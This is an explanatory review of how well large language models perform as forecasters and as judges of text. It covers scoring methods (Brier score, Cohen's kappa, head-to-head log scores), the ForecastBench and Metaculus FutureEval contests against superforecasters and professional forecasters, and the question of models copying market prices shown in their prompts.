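# Large language models as forecasters and judges: how well they match people, and where their errors come from

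## How models forecast and judge, and how each is scored

A large language model (LLM, or model) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to a written prompt. Researchers and companies now use these models for two jobs that people used to do, forecasting and judging. In forecasting, the model gives a probability for a future event. The forecaster may be an LLM alone or an LLM inside a larger program with search and other tools. In judging, the model scores a piece of text or picks the better of two. Papers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge".

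In January 2025 President Trump ordered that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed the Gulf of America. Forecasters in a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus then had to give a probability, between 0 and 1, that the reference site WorldAtlas.com would display the new name before July 1, 2025. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time, so the question resolved No.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first large study of model judges, includes an example in which GPT-4 judges two other models' answers. A user asks what happens if the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds, and then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. Response A, from LLaMA-13B, repeats with small variations that the purchases increase the money supply. Response B, from Vicuna-13B, has a short paragraph each on interest rates,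 inflation and employment. GPT-4 picks B as more helpful, relevant and detailed.

### From a question to a probability

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the task as estimating the probability that an event happens, given only the information available before the forecast is made. The simplest method is to put the question in the prompt and ask the model for a probability. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) did this with 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, so the models could rely only on their training. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of questions about future events, also tested richer prompts. Some included instructions for reasoning through the question step by step, some added summaries of recent news, and some added the current forecast of a human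 crowd.

The prompts are often plainly worded. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) uses one prompt to have the model summarize a news article in at most eight bullet points that would help a forecaster. The forecasting prompt then opens with "You are an expert superforecaster, familiar with the work of Tetlock and others" and requires a probability between 0 and 1. Philip Tetlock is the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments made superforecasters known. A second version of the prompt adds a warning that most questions of this kind resolve No, and that news coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen.

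More elaborate systems let the model decide what to look up. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) gave the WorldAtlas question to a program that runs for at most ten steps. At each step the model chooses an action, such as searching the web or opening a page, reads the result, and rewrites a short record of its current probability and the evidence for and against. In one run the probability started at 0.50 because the model had no information yet. After a first search, the model noted that renaming attempts usually fail and lowered the probability to 0.05. It then found that Trump had signed the order and that Google Maps had changed its label, and raised the probability to 0.65, where it stayed for seven more steps. In its final pass of reasoning, the model for the first time gave weight to the fact that WorldAtlas uses static map images, which someone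 has to edit by hand, and it submitted 0.28. Four other runs of the same program on the same question did not take this into account, and the average of all five was 0.57.

Murphy ran this test after the deadline had passed, so it was a backtest. In a backtest, a model "forecasts" events that have already been decided, as if from an earlier date. Backtests always risk temporal leakage, which happens when information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the model through its training or a search. Murphy filtered search results by date to guard against this.

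Because single runs vary so much, *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) uses several agents that search independently. A supervising model then looks for conflicts in their reasoning and runs extra searches to resolve them. Alur and colleagues find that LLM forecasts lean towards 0.5, so that an event with a true probability of 0.85 may get a forecast of 0.6. As a last step, they correct for this statistically by moving forecasts away from 0.5, so the published number can differ a good deal from anything the model wrote. One such correction doubles the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). It turns 0.8 into 0.94 and 0.2 into 0.06, and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

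### From responses to a verdict

A judge's prompt contains the original question, one or more responses, and instructions. For pairwise comparison, Zheng and colleagues told the judge to compare two responses on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, ignore their order and length, write a short explanation, and end with a fixed label for A, B or a tie. Comparing every system with every other takes 45 pairings per question for 10 systems and 190 for 20. Pairwise comparison is also prone to position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same response won both times.

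The judge can instead score one response at a time, say from 1 to 10. This takes far fewer calls, and the prompt contains no competing answer. But the scores may not show small differences between two good answers, and the scale may shift when someone changes the judge model. If a correct solution exists, the prompt can include it as a reference.

A rubric breaks the verdict into parts. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examines rubrics in which the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion in a list, and every task can have its own list. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, has the judge score ten dimensions, including the correctness of the result, the coverage of the issues, the legal grounds, and the application of the rule to the facts. The judge receives the task, a reference solution and the answer, but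 no information about who or what wrote the answer. This helps against self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs beyond what their quality warrants, although an unsigned text can still carry its author's style.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

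Here pᵢ is the forecast on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25, whatever happens. On the WorldAtlas question, the run that ended at 0.28 scored 0.08, and the five-run average of 0.57 scored 0.32.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means, in the definition of *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), that the perfect probabilistic forecast gets the best expected score. A line of algebra shows why. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected cost is

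q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it vanishes when p = q. A forecaster who thinks 0.8 is right gains nothing by reporting 0.95. The second term depends only on the question, so even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.25 on a fair coin toss and almost 0 on a near-certainty. Brier scores from two different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare. Murphy attributes 62% of the variance in performance to differences in question difficulty.

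Calibration is a separate property, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) warns that a lower calibration error does not necessarily mean a lower Brier score. In an invented example that shows why, 300 of 1,000 questions resolve Yes, with 250 of them in one half of the set and 50 in the other.

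| Forecaster | Forecast where 250 of 500 happen | Forecast where 50 of 500 happen | Calibration penalty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Sorted | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Bold | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

Flat is perfectly calibrated because 30% of all the events happen, but its forecasts carry no information about any particular question. Sorted is just as well calibrated and also separates the two halves of the questions. Bold's forecasts are too extreme, but it still scores better than Flat. The columns follow a standard decomposition, also used by Li and colleagues, in which the Brier score equals the calibration penalty, minus resolution, plus the uncertainty of the outcomes. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate questions with different rates of Yes. Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate of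 Yes, so it is the same for every forecaster, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Statisticians describe the aim as "sharpness subject to calibration", which means making forecasts as close to 0% or 100% as possible while still matching how often the events happen.

A score of 0.25 is therefore often too easy to beat. On questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025, four Claude models (Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.1 and 4.6) scored between 0.183 and 0.192 without search in the test by Li and colleagues. A constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved Yes scored 0.216, so reading the questions improved the models' scores by only 0.024 to 0.033. Even some of that gain may come from leakage, since by the dates that Li and colleagues list, the training data of all but Opus 4.1 ran past June 30. The constant forecast has a slight advantage, because Li and colleagues computed it from the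 outcomes, and no forecaster could have known that share exactly beforehand. It is still a far better baseline than 0.25 for checking whether a low score reflects knowledge of individual events.

### Scoring a verdict

Researchers usually score a judge against human labels, which are ratings or preferences that people gave the same items. Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters, here the model and a person, give the same verdict. Like a raw Brier score, it can make a rater with no skill look good. If people prefer response A in 90% of the pairs, a judge that always picks A without reading the responses agrees with them 90% of the time.

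Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each chose at random but kept their own overall proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect. Suppose a judge and a human rater agree on 85% of pairs, and each chooses A half the time. By chance, they would both choose A on 25% of pairs and both choose B on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If they still agree on 85% but each chooses A 90% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. A judge that always picks A would agree with this human rater on 90% of pairs but have a kappa of 0.

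A published agreement figure means little unless the reader knows how ties were handled. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges and report that 85% agreement on the MT-Bench questions of Zheng and colleagues corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which kappa corrects for. But they also describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced between A, B and tie, which would make chance agreement about one third and kappa about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because their percent agreement leaves out every pair that the human rater called a tie, while their kappa appears to include those pairs.

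A judge can also be tested for reliability, meaning whether it gives the same answer when shown the same prompt again. A reliable judge may still lack validity, meaning that its answers are wrong. For example, a judge that always chose the first response in the prompt would be perfectly reliable, but its choices would not depend on the quality of the responses.

### Which people

Whether a model can stand in for people depends on which people it is compared with. Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public, through the survey platform Prolific and Facebook advertisements, and 39 superforecasters, people selected for an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Each member of the public forecast 20 questions in a one-hour survey. The superforecasters had nine days, and from about halfway through they could read one another's forecasts and reasons. Karger and colleagues scored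 the median forecast of each group. A median of several forecasts tends to be better than most of the individual forecasts, so equalling "the superforecasters" in this sense is harder for a model than equalling one of them.

Professional forecasters are another benchmark. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares forecasting programs with a team of ten Metaculus Pro Forecasters. Many studies recruit no people and instead use the market price, meaning the probability implied by trading or crowd forecasts on a prediction platform.

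The human labels used to score model judges come from crowds or experts. Zheng and colleagues used both. Their crowd was visitors to a public website, from 2,114 internet addresses, who voted on answers to their own questions. Their 58 "expert-level" raters were mostly graduate students, so "expert" in this literature can mean a careful, educated reader as well as a specialist in the subject. The difference matters for questions of German law, such as those in *BenGER*, which checks its judge against several human graders on a subset of the legal tasks.

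### Matching people and being right

Forecasts are scored against what happens. By July 1, 2025, WorldAtlas had either displayed the new name or not, so scoring the forecasts didn't depend on anyone's opinion of them. A single outcome is weak evidence about a single forecast, since a No is compatible with a forecast of either 0.28 or 0.57, but over hundreds of questions the scores show which forecaster is better.

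Even forecasts are sometimes scored by their agreement with people until the outcome is known. Some questions take years to resolve. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives the example "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" Until a market question resolves, Karger and colleagues score a forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast of the previous day. They argue that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches, which is reasonable for an average over many questions. But a forecaster who knows better than the crowd is penalized until the question resolves. If the crowd's forecast is 0.6 and a model's is 0.9, the model's penalty is 0.09. If the event then happens, the model's penalty falls to 0.01, while the crowd's is 0.16.

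Most verdicts, unlike forecasts, are never settled by a later event, so judges are scored against human raters, who disagree among themselves. Zheng and colleagues found that two human raters picked the same response in 81% of the cases where neither called a tie. If we assume that every pair has one right answer and that raters err independently and equally often, 81% agreement means that each rater is right about 89% of the time. A judge that was always right would then agree with any one rater on only about 89% of pairs. If raters instead share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, a judge with the same bias can agree with them more often than a judge that is always right.

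In the Federal Reserve example, Response B includes the claim that bond purchases may raise interest rates on mortgages and car loans. Bond purchases usually lower these rates, because they raise bond prices and reduce yields. GPT-4 called the answer accurate. B was still the better response, and most readers would have chosen it, so GPT-4's verdict counts as correct when scored against human preference, even though its stated reason is partly false. In another example from Zheng and colleagues, a logic puzzle about fruit prices, both responses were wrong. GPT-4 described both as accurate and chose the one with the clearer explanation, although it solved the puzzle correctly when asked to solve it separately.

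Some tests of judges avoid the difficulty by using tasks with a checkable answer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) separates datasets whose reference labels are preferences from those whose labels record whether the final answer is correct. The type of label can greatly change how judges compare. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B were nearly level on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, with kappas of 0.49 and 0.47. On JudgeBench, where the labels record correctness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.28.

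## Live contests between models and human forecasters

In a live contest, people and models forecast events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so temporal leakage is impossible. The organizers score the forecasts as the outcomes become known. But skilled human forecasters are expensive, so each contest has only a small number of human forecasts to compare with the models'.

Most of the evidence comes from two series. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has many questions, but it compares each new model with forecasts that superforecasters made once, in July 2024. In FutureEval, run by Metaculus, a team of professional forecasters answers some of the same questions as the models, which keeps the human benchmark current but limits the comparison to about a hundred questions.

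### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks the institute releases 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data series. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by the end of September 2025. The overall score gives the two halves equal weight.

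In the July 2024 round, superforecasters, members of the public and models answered the same 200 questions. At least three superforecasters answered each question, and on average eight did. Karger and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.096 for the superforecasters' median forecast and 0.121 for the public's. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 when its prompt included the crowd's forecast on market questions, and 0.136 without it. The superforecasters' lead over the best model was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

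Newer models answer newer questions, which may be easier or harder, so the institute replaced the plain Brier score with a difficulty-adjusted one. For market questions, it estimates difficulty from the market's own Brier score. For dataset questions, it fits a statistical model in which every score is a sum of three parts:

score of forecaster i on question j = aᵢ + bⱼ + error

Here aᵢ stands for the forecaster's general accuracy and bⱼ for the question's difficulty. This makes it possible to compare people and models that answered different questions. Suppose superforecasters score 0.10 on the 2024 questions and an older model scores 0.14. A year later, the older model scores 0.18 on a new set, and a newer model scores 0.15. The newer model's raw score is 0.05 worse than the superforecasters'. But the older model's results suggest that the new set is harder by 0.04, so the newer model's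 adjusted score is 0.11, only 0.01 worse than the superforecasters'.

The calculation assumes that the older model is as accurate on the new questions as it was on the old ones, but models lose accuracy as their training data ages. In a May 2026 review, Metaculus cites a benchmark on which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years. Unless the adjustment allows for this decline, it will make the new questions look harder than they are and the newest models look better than they are.

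### From a clear gap to no detectable gap

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported an adjusted score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' score was 68% of the way from that of a constant forecast of 0.5 to a perfect score. GPT-4.5's was 60% of the way, partly because the model copied market prices from its prompt. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. From the trend in model scores, Bastani and colleagues projected that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the comparison depended entirely on the adjustment.

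The institute also opened a leaderboard to outside teams, who could use search, fine-tuning or any other aid. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that by January 2026 two of these teams' entries shared second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. For the simpler entry, Elon Musk's company xAI gave a preview of its Grok 4.20 model the question, web search and a tool for running code, and averaged eight forecasts. In the other, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, a model wrote sub-questions and search queries, a program retrieved and filtered recent articles, several models made forecasts, and another model read their reasoning and chose a final probability.

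In March 2026 the institute began publishing results on the Brier Index, a scale on which always answering 0.5 scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The published values fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that superforecasters still led the best AI system on market questions that spring, by 80.3 to 75.8.

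By July, the superforecasters' lead over several systems was no longer statistically significant, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system ranked first among the AI entries, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. This means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the superforecasters' favour about 41% of the time. Two xAI entries had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because dataset questions reward looking up many numbers and computing base rates, which suits a machine.

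The economist and journalist Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports early-autumn index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialized AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for plain models. The superforecasters' 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, noticeably worse than their 0.081 in October 2025. They had made no new forecasts in between, so the change must come from the scoring, as more questions resolved and the estimates of difficulty shifted. Scores on this leaderboard are therefore mainly useful for comparing forecasters on the same date.

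The institute described the comparison with 2024 as an extrapolation "that grows less reliable over time", warned that the ranking could change as more questions resolve, and said that the results were more consistent with parity than with superiority. Standings have already shifted on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. Four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but only one did in April. By July, 17 entries ranked above them.

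### The dispute over the 2024 baseline

Good Judgment answered the July announcement within weeks. It sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest, although it also uses AI in its own work. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, objects that the institute compares improving software with a "frozen human baseline", that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone, and that many of the questions are not the kind decision-makers ask.

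The institute concedes the first point. It is hard to know which way the resulting error runs, because the difficulty adjustment could favour either side. The old baseline may now be too low because human forecasters have better tools. The Metaculus review mentions an experiment with 991 participants in which a GPT-4 Turbo assistant made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. A superforecaster in 2026 can use much stronger models.

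The superforecasters in the 2024 round could discuss each question in the second half of the round, but they did not form standing teams or update their forecasts over the following weeks. Good Judgment usually puts 16 or more people on a question, twice the average in the 2024 round, and adds "red teams" and regular updates. It cites randomized trials in which teams of forecasters beat individuals. The 2024 figures therefore probably understate what superforecasters can do at their best, though nobody has measured by how much.

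On the choice of questions, Good Judgment gives two examples that the institute classes as market questions: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both resemble dataset questions. The dataset templates and their sources have been public since the first round, so developers can tune their systems to them, whereas the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time. These points weaken any inference from the result to types of question outside ForecastBench, but they do not undermine the result for the types it includes.

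Superforecasters raised another problem in a survey the institute published in February 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who noted that with enough AI entries, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. The top entry in a large field is usually both good and lucky, and testing it on the same questions used to pick it counts the luck as skill. The survey's median superforecaster still expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033).

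Some of Good Judgment's evidence is now out of date. In spring it argued that superforecasters kept their widest lead on market questions, but three months later Cassi's system was ahead on those questions. In July it cited Metaculus's statement that professional forecasters had won every quarterly contest "by a large margin", but that statement covered the seasons up to mid-2025, and the next two were very close. Good Judgment also says that LLMs have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, but it calls this a small sample and gives no figures.

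The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the old baseline. Harford reports that the human forecasts were still being gathered, and the institute does not appear to have published results since. Good Judgment would prefer a contest with continual updating and questions that real decision-makers nominate.

### Metaculus FutureEval

Metaculus calls its AI entrants bots. Most are programs that developers, many of them hobbyists, build around commercial models. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers 173 bots and 297 questions from the spring 2026 season. Ten Metaculus Pros, forecasters the platform selects for their record and their clearly explained reasoning, answered a random 99 of these questions. They had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots submitted their forecasts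 in the last hour and a half of those three days and could not see what the Pros had said.

The main comparison is between two teams. All ten Pros form one, and the other consists of the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer. Metaculus thus picks the bots on one set of questions and tests them on another, so that luck in the selection does not carry over into the result. On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to whatever actually happened:

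head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Suppose the bots give an event a probability of 0.6 and the Pros give it 0.7. The bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15, if the event happens, and 100 × ln(0.4/0.3), or about +29, if it does not. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. Unlike a Brier score, this score has no limit, so a team can lose more points on one confident mistake than it gains on many good forecasts. For example, the bots lose about 230 points if they give 0.01 to an event that happens and the Pros give it 0.10.

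The last column of the table converts each season's average back into probabilities. In Q2 2025, for example, the bot team typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pro team did.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, compared with the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
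| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 0.3% lower |

The interval for summer is calculated from the two-sided p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. The results include no comparison with Pros for autumn 2025.

For the first four seasons the bots showed no steady improvement, and then most of the gap closed at once. Better models probably explain much of this. The ten best-placed developers who answered a survey after the spring season all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. That spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by more when they won. The bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numerical ones, although there were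 only nine multiple-choice questions.

Individual Pros remain hard to beat. In spring, Pros took nine of the top ten places on a combined leaderboard. In summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten. The bot team can still nearly match the Pro team because taking the median partly cancels out different bots' errors. In spring the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The individual ranking also depends on total points, which penalizes bots that miss questions. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had a higher average than six of the ten Pros but came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

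Adding more bots helps only up to a point. In summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the ten best bots had been in 2024. Spring showed the same pattern, with performance declining once the team grew beyond about ten. A median cancels errors that point in different directions. It cannot cancel an error that most of the bots share, and in a field this large the median belongs to the mediocre majority. ("AI" forecasts in a contest can therefore mean very different things, depending on who chose the systems and how.)

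### Why a missing difference does not show equality

When a test finds no significant difference between two forecasters, they may be equally good, or there may have been too few questions to tell them apart. For example, in FutureEval's Q4 2024 season, the bot team scored −8.9 with p = 0.079, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The bots lost clearly in the season before and in the two seasons after, so the Q4 result is not good evidence of parity.

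The interval is more informative than the p-value. In spring it ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which rules out a deficit close to the 20 points of mid-2025 but is consistent with a small lead for either side. In summer the average was closer to zero but the interval was wider, so the summer result is weaker evidence of equality despite its higher p-value. To claim that two teams are equal, one would have to set the largest difference that still counts as equal and show that the whole interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 5 points, the spring result would meet this standard but the summer result would not.

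A contest of this size cannot reliably detect very small gaps. The spring interval implies that scores varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 18 points. With that much variation, Metaculus would need around 1,650 shared questions, rather than 99, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points. Metaculus warns against reading the spring result as a tie.

On ForecastBench, the institute describes both Cassi's system (p = 0.41) and the DeepMind entry (p = 0.14) as indistinguishable from superforecasters, but the evidence of a difference is stronger for the DeepMind entry. That result leans towards the superforecasters, but not strongly enough to conclude that they forecast better.

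### The Metaculus Cups

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal tournament on topical questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a system from the company Preseen came third in the Spring 2026 Cup. Bots were doing better partway through the Summer Cup. In the interim standings of 20 August, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of a human with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that models could not compete with the best people, but he has since changed his mind.

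*The Economist* reported in a headline on 16 September 2026 that AI now beats some of the best human forecasters. In November, the blogger Alexander (2026) cited that report in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* for the claim that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance". That claim is broader than the headline, and in both FutureEval seasons of 2026 the Pro team still finished narrowly ahead of the bot team. The Fall Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

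De Neufville compares the Cups to exhibition matches, and they deserve less weight than FutureEval. A Cup has few questions and many entrants, so luck strongly affects who wins. Entry is open to anyone, but the strongest human forecasters might not take part. Metaculus also reveals the crowd's forecast while questions are open, so entrants can use it in their own forecasts, whereas the bots in FutureEval never see the Pros' forecasts.

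A forecaster's rank in an open contest also depends heavily on who counts as a competitor. A plain bot that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd in the Spring Cup among 1,130 people, in the top 3%. But most of those people answered only some of the questions and missed the points from the rest. Metaculus also ranks the bot 33rd among the 54 people who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which puts it in the lower half.

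### Specialized systems and plain models

Most systems that match top forecasters are specialized. They run several rounds of search, use several models and combine the models' forecasts in a final step. Metaculus tests plainer setups by entering its own bots, each of which runs a different LLM with the same prompt of about 30 lines, a news search and five forecasts per question. One of these bots came first in Q1 2025 and another came second of 96 in Q2 2025, but by spring 2026 the best of them, which ran GPT-5.1, placed only 18th of 173.

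Metaculus estimated from the autumn 2025 season that a good surrounding program improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. The five best specialized bots beat their plain counterparts by 5 to 11 points per question, and plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. In November 2026, Alexander estimated the benefit at six months of progress. The spring rankings probably exaggerate the benefit of the surrounding program, because developers could switch to newer models during the season while Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged. Nine of the ten leading survey respondents used GPT-5.4, so part of their advantage over a GPT-5.1 bot came from the newer model.

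How long a model reasons also matters. Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard and a higher-reasoning version, and the higher-reasoning version did better in all eight cases. GPT-5.1's average score against the other in-house bots rose from 4.56 to 11.32.

Specialized systems score much higher than plain ones on ForecastBench, at 68.8 against a little over 61, and the general public scores 62.8. The plain systems' position below the public seems to contradict the October 2025 result, when many models outranked the public. The results likely differ because the October ranking came mainly from the leaderboard on which models received market forecasts, while Harford's figure for plain models probably comes from the one on which they did not. Someone who types a question into a chatbot will probably get a less accurate forecast than Cassi's system would give.

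### Questions outside the contests

Almost all the evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away. FutureEval's spring questions resolved between January and May 2026. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but the long-range ones have not resolved, and its scores so far are weighted towards short horizons and dataset questions. Reading the latest news quickly gives a system an advantage in one-month forecasts that may be smaller in five-year forecasts.

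Rare events are a problem for any contest that averages scores. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000. A forecaster who says 0.01 overstates the risk tenfold, but this worsens their expected Brier score by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. The difference between the best model and the superforecasters in October 2025 was about 250 times as large. The tenfold error would matter a great deal to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster, but it would barely affect a leaderboard. The logarithmic score that Metaculus uses penalizes the opposite mistake, calling a real danger negligible, but only when such an event occurs, which may never happen in a set of 99 questions.

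Decision-makers also want more than the probability of a single event. Most of Good Judgment's clients want probabilities across several outcomes or a range of values, together with the reasoning. They may want to know what would happen if they chose one policy over another. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, although the institute planned to add forecasts of numerical ranges in autumn 2026. Forecasting also requires someone to write the questions, and neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval scores that work. In Good Judgment's trials, models wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or did not make clear what would count as a Yes.

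## Comparing model forecasts with the market price

A market price already combines what many traders know. On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, the standard prompts for market questions include the price, so a model can score well by copying it. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, then the best model on market questions, had roughly done this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

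Bastani and colleagues think a second leaderboard, where models get no prices and no tools, is a better guide to progress on market questions. Scores there were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year, compared with 0.015 on the main leaderboard. GPT-4.5 was copying prices from its prompts that were typically ten days old by the deadline, and a model with web access could have looked up the current ones. Once models look up prices without being told to, leaving them out of the prompt will no longer hide them.

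### The score for submitting the shown price

One remedy is to calculate what a forecaster would score by only copying the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) does this using ForecastBench's public data, which include 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. The author is pseudonymous, so nobody can check their credentials, but anyone can rerun the calculation with the public code.

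Because ForecastBench takes the market's own error as the difficulty of a market question, a forecaster's adjusted score, a, is its Brier score minus that of the market price on the day forecasts are due. The leaderboard converts it into the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(C + a))

Here C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions, which was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026. A model that submits the due-date price gets a = 0 and an index of 72.26. But the prompts contain the older price, whose Brier score is worse by 0.0076, so a model that submits that price unchanged gets an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.93.

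| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 50 | 0.250 |
| Plain models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Plain models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Shown price, unchanged | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Due-date price | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The figures for plain models are medians from paired runs, in which ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. Including the price improved 29 of 30 runs, with a median gain of 15.66 index points. That gain is larger than the 8.5-point gap between plain models with the price and Cassi's system. Even with the price, the plain models scored below the price itself, so their changes to it made the forecasts worse overall.

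The superforecasters also had a market price for each of their 90 market questions, and one of them wrote of a question, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." On the 57 questions that have resolved, their median forecast has a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the due-date price. This lead of 0.017 has stayed the same, but their published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the whole pool of resolved questions had become harder, which raised C by 37%. A forecaster's lead over the price is therefore easier to compare across dates than the forecaster's index.

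### Testing 527 entries at once

Dominus then tested the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. For each entry, Dominus redrew the questions at random 2,000 times to estimate how much its average lead or deficit could vary by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better.

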